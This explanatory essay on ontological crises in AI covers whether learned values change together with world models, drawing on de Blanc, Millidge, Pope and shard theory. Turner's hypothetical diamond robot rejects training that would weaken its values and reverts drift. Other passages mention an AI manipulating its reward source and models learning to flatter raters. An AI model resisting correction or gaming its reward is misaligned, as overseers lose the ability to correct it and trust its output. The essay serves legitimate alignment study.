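# The gradualist argument that an AI's learned values change together with its world model

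## What an ontological crisis is, and how a neural network learns values

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goals are no longer well defined in its current ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe and predict the world. This happens when the agent adopts a better set of concepts but its goals still refer to things that only the old set contains. It can happen to people too. The reference entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Aims such as obeying God's will no longer refer to anything in the believer's new view of the world, so the person has to rebuild a set of preferences.

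Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) formulates the problem mathematically for artificial agents. In one of its examples, a programmer builds an agent that knows only classical physics and gives it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. This goal is easy to specify in classical terms because temperature depends on how atoms move. Then the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now predicts the world better but cannot tell which states of it are desirable. Physicists have a quantum account of temperature, but somebody has to supply the link between the two theories, and the programmer's goal does not include it.

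The outcome depends on how the agent responds. The LessWrong entry describes an AI that keeps acting on its outdated goals, which could at worst threaten human survival, and an AI that can no longer make sense of the world and so poses no threat. An AI might also re-evaluate its preferences and end up with hostile ones, and its makers might not notice until something went wrong.

A designer can avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever theory the agent holds. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, has a goal of this kind. It always acts to maximize the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent with such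 a goal may also try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's alternative was to translate the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in O₀, with higher numbers for better states. U can't be applied directly to O₁ because O₁ has different states, so the agent needs a map φ from each state of O₁ to the state of O₀ that it most resembles. The agent evaluates a new state by applying φ and then applying U to the result. The combined function, written U∘φ, is a utility function on O₁.

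New states don't always have an exact counterpart among the old ones, so φ returns a probability distribution over old states instead of a single state. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc's method for finding φ is restricted to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. With a good φ, the agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should agree about sensor readings. Translating back requires a second map, from O₀ to O₁,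 and the method fits both maps together to minimize the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent stands in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can step left or right, but stepping into an end wall doesn't move it. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 on the fourth square and 0 on the other three. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares.

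Most people would say that the agent should now go to the new right end. De Blanc allowed that one might make a weaker case for the square just before it, since the corridor turned out longer than expected. Any other answer seems wrong. A simple program searched for the two maps by hill climbing, starting from random values and making small changes that reduced the mismatch. The search sometimes got stuck in worse solutions. The best of ten runs gave the following φ. Each column shows how one new square divides among the old ones, and the last row is the translated utility.

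| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **U∘φ** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0, as we would intuitively expect. This is largely because each end of the corridor produces a sensor reading that no other square produces, so each end of the new model matches one end of the old model. The three squares between the ends all produce the same reading, and the new middle square is split almost evenly between two old ones.

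A different goal would have translated less neatly. If the programmer had wanted the agent on the old third square, the same φ would give utility 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the new middle square. The agent could act on these utilities, but the arithmetic doesn't show that they match what the programmer meant. There is a separate dispute about which translation of a goal is the right one.

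De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and defined only for a certain class of models. It is also computationally intractable for large models. In the corridor example, φ has twenty entries. For two models with a million states each, it would have a trillion, and a model of anything like the real world would need far more than a million states. De Blanc also assumed that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and left continuous models to later work. The paper's stated purpose was to get other people working on the problem.

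### Where a trained network's goals come from

The corridor agent has a utility function U because a programmer assigned a number to each of the four squares. De Blanc pointed out that this only works if the programmer can understand the agent's ontology. Programmers usually can when they designed the ontology themselves, but may not be able to when the agent learned it from experience. The systems behind today's chatbots learn their ontologies from experience, and nobody writes down their goals either.

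These systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and large models have billions or trillions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts deep learning, the method used to build these networks, with ordinary programming, in which people write the instructions by hand. In deep learning, developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the training procedure sets the weights.

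A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models, Lambert uses the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The network turns these words into patterns of activity in its units, and each layer reworks the pattern it receives from the layer before. A *representation* is the pattern of activity with which a network encodes an input or a concept. In networks that process images, early layers tend to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to complex things such as faces. In a language model, a later layer might encode that the sentence calls for the name of a particular officeholder. The network learns these patterns in training, without anyone designing them by hand.

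Training uses a measure of error called the *loss*. Suppose the training text continues with "George" and the network gave this word a probability of 20 percent. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. The training algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves the weights slightly that way. This change is a *gradient update*. Afterwards the network might give "George" 21 percent, for a loss of about 1.56.

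*Pretraining* is this procedure repeated over a very large body of text. Developers often use between 5 trillion and 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert, and the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To predict such varied text well, a network must learn a good deal about what the text describes, including who held which office and when. A *world model* is the part of a system's learned computation that predicts what is true and what will happen. Unlike the model in the corridor example, a network's world model is not written out as a list of states that someone could read.

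A network fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed the sentence about 2006 with George W. Bush, then ran on to the governor of Florida and John McCain's seat in the Senate. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which answered that Bush was president, gave the dates of both his terms and stopped. Both models produced the fact about Bush, but the further training changed the kind of reply the network tends to give.

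This further training, called *post-training*, comes after a model has learned to predict text and is meant to shape its conduct and character. It often begins with examples of good answers, which the network learns to predict the same way it learned to predict other text. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the network produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called a *reward*, and gradient updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

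For many tasks nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. People or other AI systems pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The gap between the scores represents how likely a judge is to prefer the higher-scoring answer, with a 2-point gap corresponding to about 88 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

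Some reinforcement learning methods also train a *value function*, which estimates the future reward to expect from a given situation. Partway through an answer, before any reward has arrived, the estimate should be high if the answer so far reads "George W. Bush" and low if it reads "Al Gore". Despite its name, a value function forecasts reward and need not match what the system as a whole tends to pursue. Here, a system's *learned values* are the dispositions, formed in training, that lead it to favor some outcomes or actions over others. Reward shapes these dispositions but is not one of them. Raters who want accuracy but reward answers that please them may end up training the system to flatter them. Lambert lists such flattery among the known side effects of training against an imperfect reward model.

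Developers sometimes write down the values they hope a model will learn. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in about eighty pages how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. The corridor agent consults de Blanc's U directly whenever it compares two squares. Anthropic instead uses the constitution in training, where it shapes Claude's dispositions through changes to the weights, so the result can differ from the text. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and call their training methods "imperfect and imprecise".

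Such training can also affect behavior well beyond its examples. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. In a later test, the model faced a dilemma itself while acting on its own through software tools, and its rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. The company found this surprising, since the training conversations involved no such action. Training on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs that behave admirably, also helped, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. No one specified a utility for any state of the world in any of these cases.

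The ontological crisis De Blanc describes arises only if a system's goal stays fixed while its world model changes. In a neural network, gradient updates to the weights produce both the values and the world model, and gradualists argue that the two therefore change together. This raises the question of whether the crisis still arises when a system learns its values as well as its world model.

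## The argument that values and world models change together

The gradualist case took shape over about ten years in blog posts and forum comments, and no single author gives all of it. At full strength it runs as follows:

1. A trained system computes its values from the representations of its own world model.
2. The same training process updates the world model and the values.
3. Each update is small.
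4. Training corrects any mismatch between the two before it grows.
5. So no moment comes at which the values have lost their object.

De Blanc's corridor agent doesn't fit this description, because its utility function doesn't change when the agent learns about the fifth square, and somebody has to work out the map φ afterwards. Gradualists think training continually supplies something like φ, in pieces too small to notice. *Co-adaptation* is this adjustment of learned values as the world model changes.

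The claim that values depend on the world model's representations is not reassuring on its own, because any change to those representations immediately disturbs the values. An agent that stored its goals separately, with its own copy of the old concepts, would keep wanting the same thing, even if it could no longer find that thing in the world. The argument therefore relies on its premises about training to show that training repairs any damage this dependence causes.

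### A worked example

Suppose a network encodes honesty in the activity of two units. When it processes an honest answer, their activity is h = (1, 0), so the first unit is fully active and the second is inactive. To compute how strongly it favors the answer, the network multiplies each activity by the matching weight in w = (1, 0) and adds the results, which gives w·h = 1×1 + 0×0 = 1.

Now suppose the world model improves and starts to encode honesty as (0, 1), a 90° rotation of the earlier pattern. The weights haven't changed, so w·h is now 0. The network can still distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, but its values no longer favor either.

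A turn of 1° does much less harm. The new pattern is about (0.99985, 0.01745), and the value falls from 1 to 0.99985, a loss of about 0.00015. If training rewards honesty as before, a gradient update can restore the value by adding a little of the new pattern to the weights:

w ← w + (1 − w·h)h

The term in brackets is the shortfall. Because h has length 1, this particular update brings w·h back to exactly 1.

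Without such corrections, ninety turns of 1° leave the pattern at (0, 1) and the value at 0, the same as one turn of 90°. So the corrections preserve the value, and the small steps only make correcting easy. In this example, a single large update could even repair the 90° turn by adding the whole of h to w. But the network would give honesty no weight until then, and the update would be possible only if training could still identify which answers were honest.

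Correction also has to reach every value that matters. Suppose that the network encodes the length of an answer as (0, 1), that it starts out indifferent to length, and that this pattern turns along with the one for honesty. The outcome then depends on what training corrects:

| Change in the representation | What training corrects | Final value of honesty | Final value of length |
|---|---|---|---|
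| One turn of 90° | Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Ninety turns of 1° | Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Ninety turns of 1° | Honesty, after every turn | 1 | −1.56 |
| Ninety turns of 1° | Honesty and length, after every turn | 1 | 0 |

When training corrects only honesty, the network ends up with an unintended strong dislike of long answers. Each correction adds weight in honesty's current direction but leaves the old weight in place, and the dislike arises because the pattern for length turns to point directly away from that old weight. Someone who monitored only honesty would never have seen an error above 0.03.

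A real network has an advantage over this toy model because its gradient updates change the representations as well as the weights that read them. If a new way of encoding honesty made the network's answers worse, training would push against the new encoding too, as long as the loss took honesty into account at that stage.

### Why an AI would have to learn its values

William Gillis gave an early version of the argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016). He was responding to the thesis, popularized by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Gillis was struck by how well people get through ontological crises. A few break down or join a cult, but most carry on. He attributed this to features that look like defects, such as the lack of a precise utility function and "the ultimate physical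 indistinction between values and models within a neural network".

A person's desires also vary with which circuits are active. Many slightly different versions of the same person therefore encounter a new view of the world, such as one with low blood sugar and another who has just come from a training session. Each version works out which desires still make sense. Some of these attempts fail and others succeed, and the results mix because all the attempts run on the same network.

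This explains how a person can still have values after a crisis, but it gives no reason to expect the same values as before. Gillis didn't expect that either, and wrote that people are "architecturally open to value drift." Gillis applied this to the paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, and argued that to become dangerous it would have to do pioneering science, which would put it through ontological crises. An AI flexible enough to survive them would probably drift away from paperclips, while one that was too rigid would never understand people well enough to outwit them. Gillis granted that this may not seem very reassuring, since the AI's new goals could be just as alien.

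*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, adds that keeping an old goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that wanted paperclips would have to keep translating between its best physics and a rough human category of bent wire. This extra work is trivial at human scale, but the essay argues that it would matter when AIs compete over very long periods. AIs that had to do it would lose to AIs whose goals fit the world as they now understand it. On this account, the winners would come to value intelligence itself, though the essay does not claim that they would treat people well.

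So someone can accept that values change with the world model and still expect them to turn out terrible. Gradualists who hope for stable values rely on training to keep correcting them toward what somebody wants, but Gillis and the 2026 essay do not.

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gave a more technical reason to expect learned values. Millidge tried to write the utility function of a paperclip maximizer by hand. One could define it on what the agent observes, so that seeing paperclips counts as good. But then paperclips would stop counting when the agent looked away, so it would do best to keep looking at the ones it has. New or improved sensors would also break the definition. Defining utility on the agent's internal picture of the world would account for paperclips that are out of sight, but it brings back the problem de Blanc described. Even if the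 agent's ontology eventually settled down, the programmer would have to know in advance how a future superintelligence represents things.

Millidge concluded that nobody could build in a fixed utility function for a complex goal in the real world. A fixed function works in chess and Go because the rules define both what exists and what counts as winning. In the real world, an agent would need a learned utility function, u_θ(x), with parameters θ trained on examples of states x paired with their utilities. Since the same kind of network would learn both this function and the world model, Millidge expected the two to generalize about equally well.

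That expectation is an assumption based on shared design. Millidge allowed that utilities might be harder to learn than facts, or that there might be too little data on them, and saw no clear evidence either way. Millidge also pointed out that a self-improving agent would have to keep enlarging its learned utility function to match its world model. Co-adaptation depends on this, and an agent could fail to do it.

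A learned utility function has other drawbacks. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to find plans that score well only because of errors in the function. Millidge thought that this would make an agent's behavior incoherent, and so less dangerous than the competent pursuit of an alien goal. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, a run of unusual experiences could also make its values drift. But its developers could correct misunderstandings with the right data, which they couldn't do with a fixed function.

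In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argued that keeping an AI's goals fully separate from its intelligence would be too inefficient to be the default. A reader objected in a forum discussion that the orthogonality thesis, as usually understood, is that for any goal there could be an AI that pursues it, whether or not its goals and intelligence are separate. An industrial control system might become very intelligent in its own way, with its goals and intelligence thoroughly entangled from the start, and still be a disaster for people. The objection seems right, since co-adaptation affects whether an AI's values keep up with its understanding, not whether they were good to begin with.

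### How values share in a better world model

Jacob Cannell, who founded a company that rents out computing power, describes an intelligent agent whose learned values depend on its world model. The world model learns by predicting what comes next. A planner uses it to predict the results of different actions, and a utility function scores those results. The scores train a value function, and the agent tends to choose actions that the value function rates highly. When a dog pins down a cat, for example, the cat's planner gives the situation a low score because it leaves the cat so few options. The value function learns from this score, and the cat then avoids situations that lead to being pinned.

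Every part of this agent depends on the world model for its account of the situation. According to a LessWrong comment, probably by the same writer, this means an AI's good values can carry over to new situations along with its capabilities, though many people fear that only the capabilities will. The comment's reasoning is that capabilities carry over because the world model does, and any good utility function has to refer to concepts in that same world model, so it can benefit too. For example, a system that wants to avoid injuring people might learn that loud noise damages hearing. If its aim refers to its concept of injury, the aim now covers loud noise without separate training.

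Another participant asked whether a better world model would therefore guarantee that an AI shares our values, and the commenter said it wouldn't. A better world model makes a better utility function possible, and an agent has to keep updating its utility function anyway to avoid an ontological crisis. But the utility function improves automatically only if the agent has already learned how to find the concepts that function depends on in its changing world model. The commenter considered learning to do this the core problem of alignment for neural networks and thought we could learn a great deal from how the human brain solves it.

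This means that the agent itself must learn de Blanc's φ. In the toy network, φ corresponds to the update that adds some of the new pattern to the weights. That update worked because the example assumed that training could pick out the honest answers after every turn. Cannell's description has a similar gap. The utility function needs some innate content to get started, and retraining the value function against it doesn't help if the utility function no longer picks out its object. The value function can also lag behind the world model for a while, even when everything else works.

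Millidge tries to fill this gap with an account of human values. In this account, a child learns words such as "fair" and "cruel" partly by predicting what others will say and do, much as a language model learns from text. The concepts occupy a space where related ideas lie close together. Rewards from experience, including other people's approval, then attach positive or negative feelings to some of these concepts, and the feelings spread to nearby concepts. No part of the brain holds a utility function that further learning can't change. Millidge called the account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

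This account would explain how values can follow concepts as they move, and also how values can go wrong without any crisis. If someone approves of one political position and keeps hearing a logically unrelated one mentioned alongside it, the repetition brings the two closer together and the approval spreads. The person has well-defined values throughout, but nobody has given them a reason for the change. Millidge thought propaganda works largely this way. In the two-unit network, a concept at right angles to honesty has a value of 0. If repetition turned its pattern to within 30° of honesty's, its value would rise to 0.87 without any change in the weights.

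If the account is roughly right, a language model should already have usable concepts of human values when post-training begins, because it has read so much text about them. Post-training would then only have to attach the right dispositions to those concepts. Millidge's evidence was that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. Human raters seemed unlikely to have scored songs of that kind, so the model had probably generalized from other political examples. Millidge had no access to the training data, however, and the example shows only that a disposition can spread widely across existing concepts, not that it would survive a change in them. Millidge also worried that systems far beyond human ability might use concepts people can't understand, which would make the right ones harder to target in training. Millidge considered the evidence on this inconclusive.

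### Evolution as a counterexample

Pessimists often respond by citing human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, so humans evolved desires that led them to have children. People later came to understand the world far better than their ancestors had, and used some of that understanding to invent contraception. This is the standard analogy for the *sharp left turn*, a hypothetical jump in an AI's capabilities that leaves it no longer aligned.

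Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the analogy fails because evolution works on two levels and AI training doesn't. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes those very slowly. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture then let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

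On this view, human abilities rose sharply because so much learning had been going to waste. AI developers waste far less, since they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope argued that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to create an inner learning process whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more computing power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

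The lack of supervision is the difference most relevant to co-adaptation. A developer can inspect a model partway through training and change the data or the rewards, whereas evolution doesn't correct a person who starts to learn desires that won't lead to children. If small corrections keep values attached to a changing world model, then evolution's failure is weak evidence about a process that has them, because evolution makes almost none within a person's lifetime.

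Pope also disputed the description of humans as trained by evolution on the savanna and then deployed in cities. Someone who uses contraception today grew up in the modern world and has learned from it since birth, so ancestral and modern humans are, in machine learning terms, separate training runs on different data. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether a single learner's values keep up or stay behind when its world model changes, and the comparison is not evidence for or against the gradualist argument.

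Some gradualists do cite evolution as evidence for their side. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, lists Pope's essay together with Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* and a 2024 post by Millidge, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. Cannell argues that evolution aligned human brains well enough, because humans have become one of the most reproductively successful species ever despite the rapid growth of culture. This conflicts with Pope's view that we can learn nothing about this question from evolution. Cannell also measures success across the whole species, whereas an ontological crisis happens to an individual agent.

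For evidence from AI itself, Pope listed eight alignment techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways of dividing a computing budget between model size and data. Pope expected no catastrophic interference between any of the techniques and any of the advances. An advance might upset a technique's settings, but ordinary engineering could fix that. Pope hadn't tested the pairs and urged others to pick a technique and an advance at random and check whether the technique still worked.

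The advances on the list make training cheaper, more stable or more efficient, or change a network's design. None of them changes what a model represents the world as being made of, which is the kind of change that causes an ontological crisis. One reader made the related objection that modest advances like these were never the worry, and that larger ones might well break alignment techniques. Even if Pope's prediction is entirely correct, it doesn't settle whether larger advances would do so.

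Pope was optimistic about larger changes on the grounds that training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. This applies the small-steps premise to behavior. Pope saw more danger in AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because odd feedback loops might carry them away from values compatible with ours. The model's current values would influence which data shapes its later values. If its current values have already shifted slightly, the next round of data may reinforce the shift, and nothing outside the loop corrects it.

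### Physics students and lost faith

People do change their world models within a single lifetime, so they offer a more direct test. In May 2026 a LessWrong reader cited them in a reply to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The reader pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics, even though the course replaces their picture of what the world is made of, much as in de Blanc's example of an agent meant to regulate temperature. People seem to keep their goals through such changes with hardly any effort.

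One participant replied that some changes in belief matter far more than others. Gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful and perfectly good creator can change what a person lives for. The same participant suggested that new beliefs about personal identity would also be more likely to change goals than learning that solid objects consist of interacting forces. The first reader objected that this description badly undersold quantum mechanics, in which, on one reading, the world has a branching tree of histories rather than a single one. That strengthens the example, since a student can accept something so strange and still want the same things.

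The two cases differ in whether the person's values depend on the concept that changed. A wish to obey God depends on the belief that God exists, but a taste for Vermeer doesn't depend on any belief about electrons. The toy network shows the difference if we give it a third unit and set w = (1, 0, 0). Patterns can then turn by any amount between the second and third units without changing any value, because both units have zero weight. A turn that involves the first unit does change values.

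The students are therefore weak evidence for co-adaptation. Their values survived mainly because the new physics had no bearing on them, and training had nothing to correct. Some of their desires, such as those for food and sex, also have bodily sources that don't depend on what the students believe about matter. The believer who loses faith is a better test, but the results are mixed. Some people in that position keep most of their moral outlook and find other grounds for it, while others reorganize their lives. Most still end up with coherent goals, as Gillis observed of crises in general, but not necessarily the goals they had before.

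The participants never agreed on what the example of the students shows. The essay's defender argued that great increases in intelligence cause ontological shifts, some of which change values, and that a college course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. The other reader replied that if the students' goals would change only with a large gain in intelligence, that gain might change the goals directly, with the new ontology as a side effect. The example can't show which explanation is right, because the course changes the students' understanding of physics but leaves their intelligence roughly the same.

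## Shard theory's account of values that survive learning

In the two-unit network, honesty kept its value because training added the new pattern to the weights after every turn. That example assumed that the network already valued honesty and that training would keep correcting it. Shard theory tries to explain both. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it with others in 2022, in posts about how people come to value things and how an AI might do so in a similar way.

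CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. A *shard* is a learned influence of this kind, which affects decisions in contexts similar to those where reward strengthened it. Shards include more than what people normally call values. Leon Lang notes in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) that most people wouldn't list donuts among their values but can still have a donut shard.

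On this view, an agent doesn't automatically learn to want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so the agent tends to repeat that computation. Lang observed that with some algorithms, the agent would behave exactly as before if the trainers stopped giving any reward. If an agent does something useless just before it earns a reward, that action also becomes more likely.

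Shards use concepts the learner already has. Pope and Turner's example is a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one. By that point the baby's behavior depends on an idea of where the juice is when it is out of sight, so the juice shard relies on the baby's world model. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) compared this account with psychology and neuroscience. It found that the emphasis on context fits types of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local. Loss of faith could be an example, since one change of belief can alter many values without a separate reward for each.

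Gaps in shard theory's account of human values matter for AI because the theory relies on comparing AI with humans. An interviewer on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced the theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and learning within a human lifetime have in common.

### A formula with two shards

Lang wrote down a simple version of the theory for a network that turns each observation o directly into probabilities for its possible actions:

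P(o) = softmax( a₁(o)·f₁(o) + a₂(o)·f₂(o) + … )

Here fᵢ(o) is the *bid* of shard i, a list with one number for each action. The higher the number, the more strongly the shard pushes the network toward that action. The factor aᵢ(o), between 0 and 1, is how active the shard is in the situation. The network adds up the weighted bids and converts the totals to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results.

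Suppose a robot can either walk to a diamond or play a game. Its diamond shard bids 2 for walking and 0 for playing, and its game shard bids 0 for walking and 2 for playing.

| Situation | Diamond shard's activation | Game shard's activation | Total for walking | Total for playing | Probability of walking to the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in view, no game | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
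| Diamond in view, game under way | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Diamond far away, game under way | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 18% |

The bids are the same in every row, and only the activations differ. So a value can stop affecting behavior if training shrinks the bid, or if the network comes to represent a situation so differently that the shard no longer activates in it, even though the bid is intact.

Lang took no position on whether real networks work like this and recommended looking inside them to find out.

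### Looking for shards in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner instead.

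The team tried to predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They used the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance still mattered after the team accounted for the number of steps, which suggested that seeing the cheese close by activates the goal of reaching it.

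About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activity that correspond to positions in the maze) tracked the location of the cheese. The team replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer could often send the network toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network probably had other circuits for finding it.

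These results fit the idea of several context-dependent goals that rely on internal concepts. They don't show that the goals are separate computations whose bids add up as in Lang's formula. The study also kept the weights fixed, so it can't show whether a goal survives when the concept it relies on changes.

Researchers have published few direct tests since. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* index page, last edited in January 2026, lists only three posts from 2025: a dialogue about reward and scheming, an essay that proposes thinking in terms of crystals, and a call for applicants to a mentorship program.

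Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a shard. Drori proposed a method, but did not test it, in a collection of short research notes titled *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. A researcher would record the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights, then analyze them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks its input down into a few recurring components. Each recurring component of the changes would count as a shard. The method might need a great deal of memory, because a single update can involve as many numbers as the model has weights, and the updates might not break down so neatly. Researchers could use the method to test the gradualist argument by checking whether the components that build a value early in training still appear after the model's concepts have changed.

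### A robot trained around diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) uses shard theory to tell a story about an AI that learns to care about diamonds while it is still unintelligent and keeps caring about them once it is very intelligent. Diamonds stand in for human values, which are much harder to define. The story counts as a success if the AI makes lots of diamonds, even if it also kills everyone. Turner made up the details to have something concrete to examine, and thought that language models were a more likely route to general AI than a robot like the one in the story.

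The robot's network first learns to predict a large dataset in which diamonds appear more often than usual. It then learns to imitate people in a simulation, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. A concept of diamonds helps with both tasks, so the network should have one by the end of this stage.

Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Turner expected the gradient updates to build something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", since the network already has the concept and only needs to connect it to movement. To prevent simpler rules such as "approach shiny things", the trainers penalize the robot for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. The robot doesn't yet know it is in training, so it can't pretend to care about diamonds to protect some other goal.

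The trainers also offer the robot gambles. It gets a negative reward for taking two diamonds for certain and a positive reward for taking a 50 percent chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the robot to favor options that lead to more diamonds.

The tasks then get harder, progressing from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving increasingly difficult mazes in the real world. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward. The world model keeps learning throughout. The robot also picks up other shards, such as ones for playing games, gaining power and winning human approval. But the diamond shard grows the most, because a diamond is present every time the robot earns a reward.

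Eventually the robot understands its own decisions well enough to predict how further training would change them. A plan that would make it care less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects the plan. It can test an update on a copy of itself first, or go back to an earlier version if its values start to drift.

The robot's shards still conflict at times. It might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to collect 100 others far away. Collecting the others first and looking at the nearby one afterward would satisfy both shards. Turner expected the robot to resolve such conflicts by rewriting itself to follow a single stable utility function, a process Turner called a *values handshake*.

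### How reward could protect a concept

The gradualist argument depends most on the period of mazes and chess games, when the robot's world model is still changing. The robot solves a maze because it expects a diamond at the end, so the reward strengthens the computation that led it there, including its use of the diamond concept. Turner described this as "job security" for the concept. As the world model grows, it may develop stranger concepts that people don't share. These have little chance of replacing the diamond concept, because decisions based on that concept already lead to reward.

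A small calculation shows how strong this protection might be. Suppose the robot's total for approaching is w₁ + w₂ and its total for staying put is 0. Here w₁ is the weight on the diamond concept, and w₂ is the weight on a new concept that is active in exactly the same situations. When the robot approaches and earns a reward, the gradient raises both weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it had assigned to approaching.

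If the robot has already learned w₁ = 2 when the new concept appears with w₂ = 0, then p is 0.88 and the push is 0.12. A robot that had learned nothing would get a push of 0.5. Both weights rise equally, so when the total reaches 4 and p reaches 0.98, the diamond concept has a weight of 3 and the new concept has a weight of 1. If both had started at 0, each would have ended at 2. The head start gives the diamond concept three-quarters of the influence instead of half. Turner similarly claimed only that reward would keep the robot from acting *exclusively* on alien concepts.

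The calculation assumes that the diamond concept continues to exist. Lang thought it would, but for a different reason: it helps the network predict the world. If Lang is right, reward mainly protects the concept's link to action, and the concept itself lasts only as long as it is useful for prediction. It may therefore disappear if the agent finds a better set of concepts.

One commenter on Turner's story called it, in effect, a claim about ontological shifts, and pointed out that it relies on *path dependence*, the influence of early learning on later learning. The commenter suspected that very large networks have little path dependence. Each update changes such a network so slightly that it may strengthen every useful concept at once, as when both weights start at 0. But larger networks usually train on more data, which might preserve path dependence. The commenter found the claim too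 good to be true, and Turner answered that this didn't make it false. Nobody in the exchange had measurements from a network whose concepts were changing.

### Why the robot needs no definition of "diamond"

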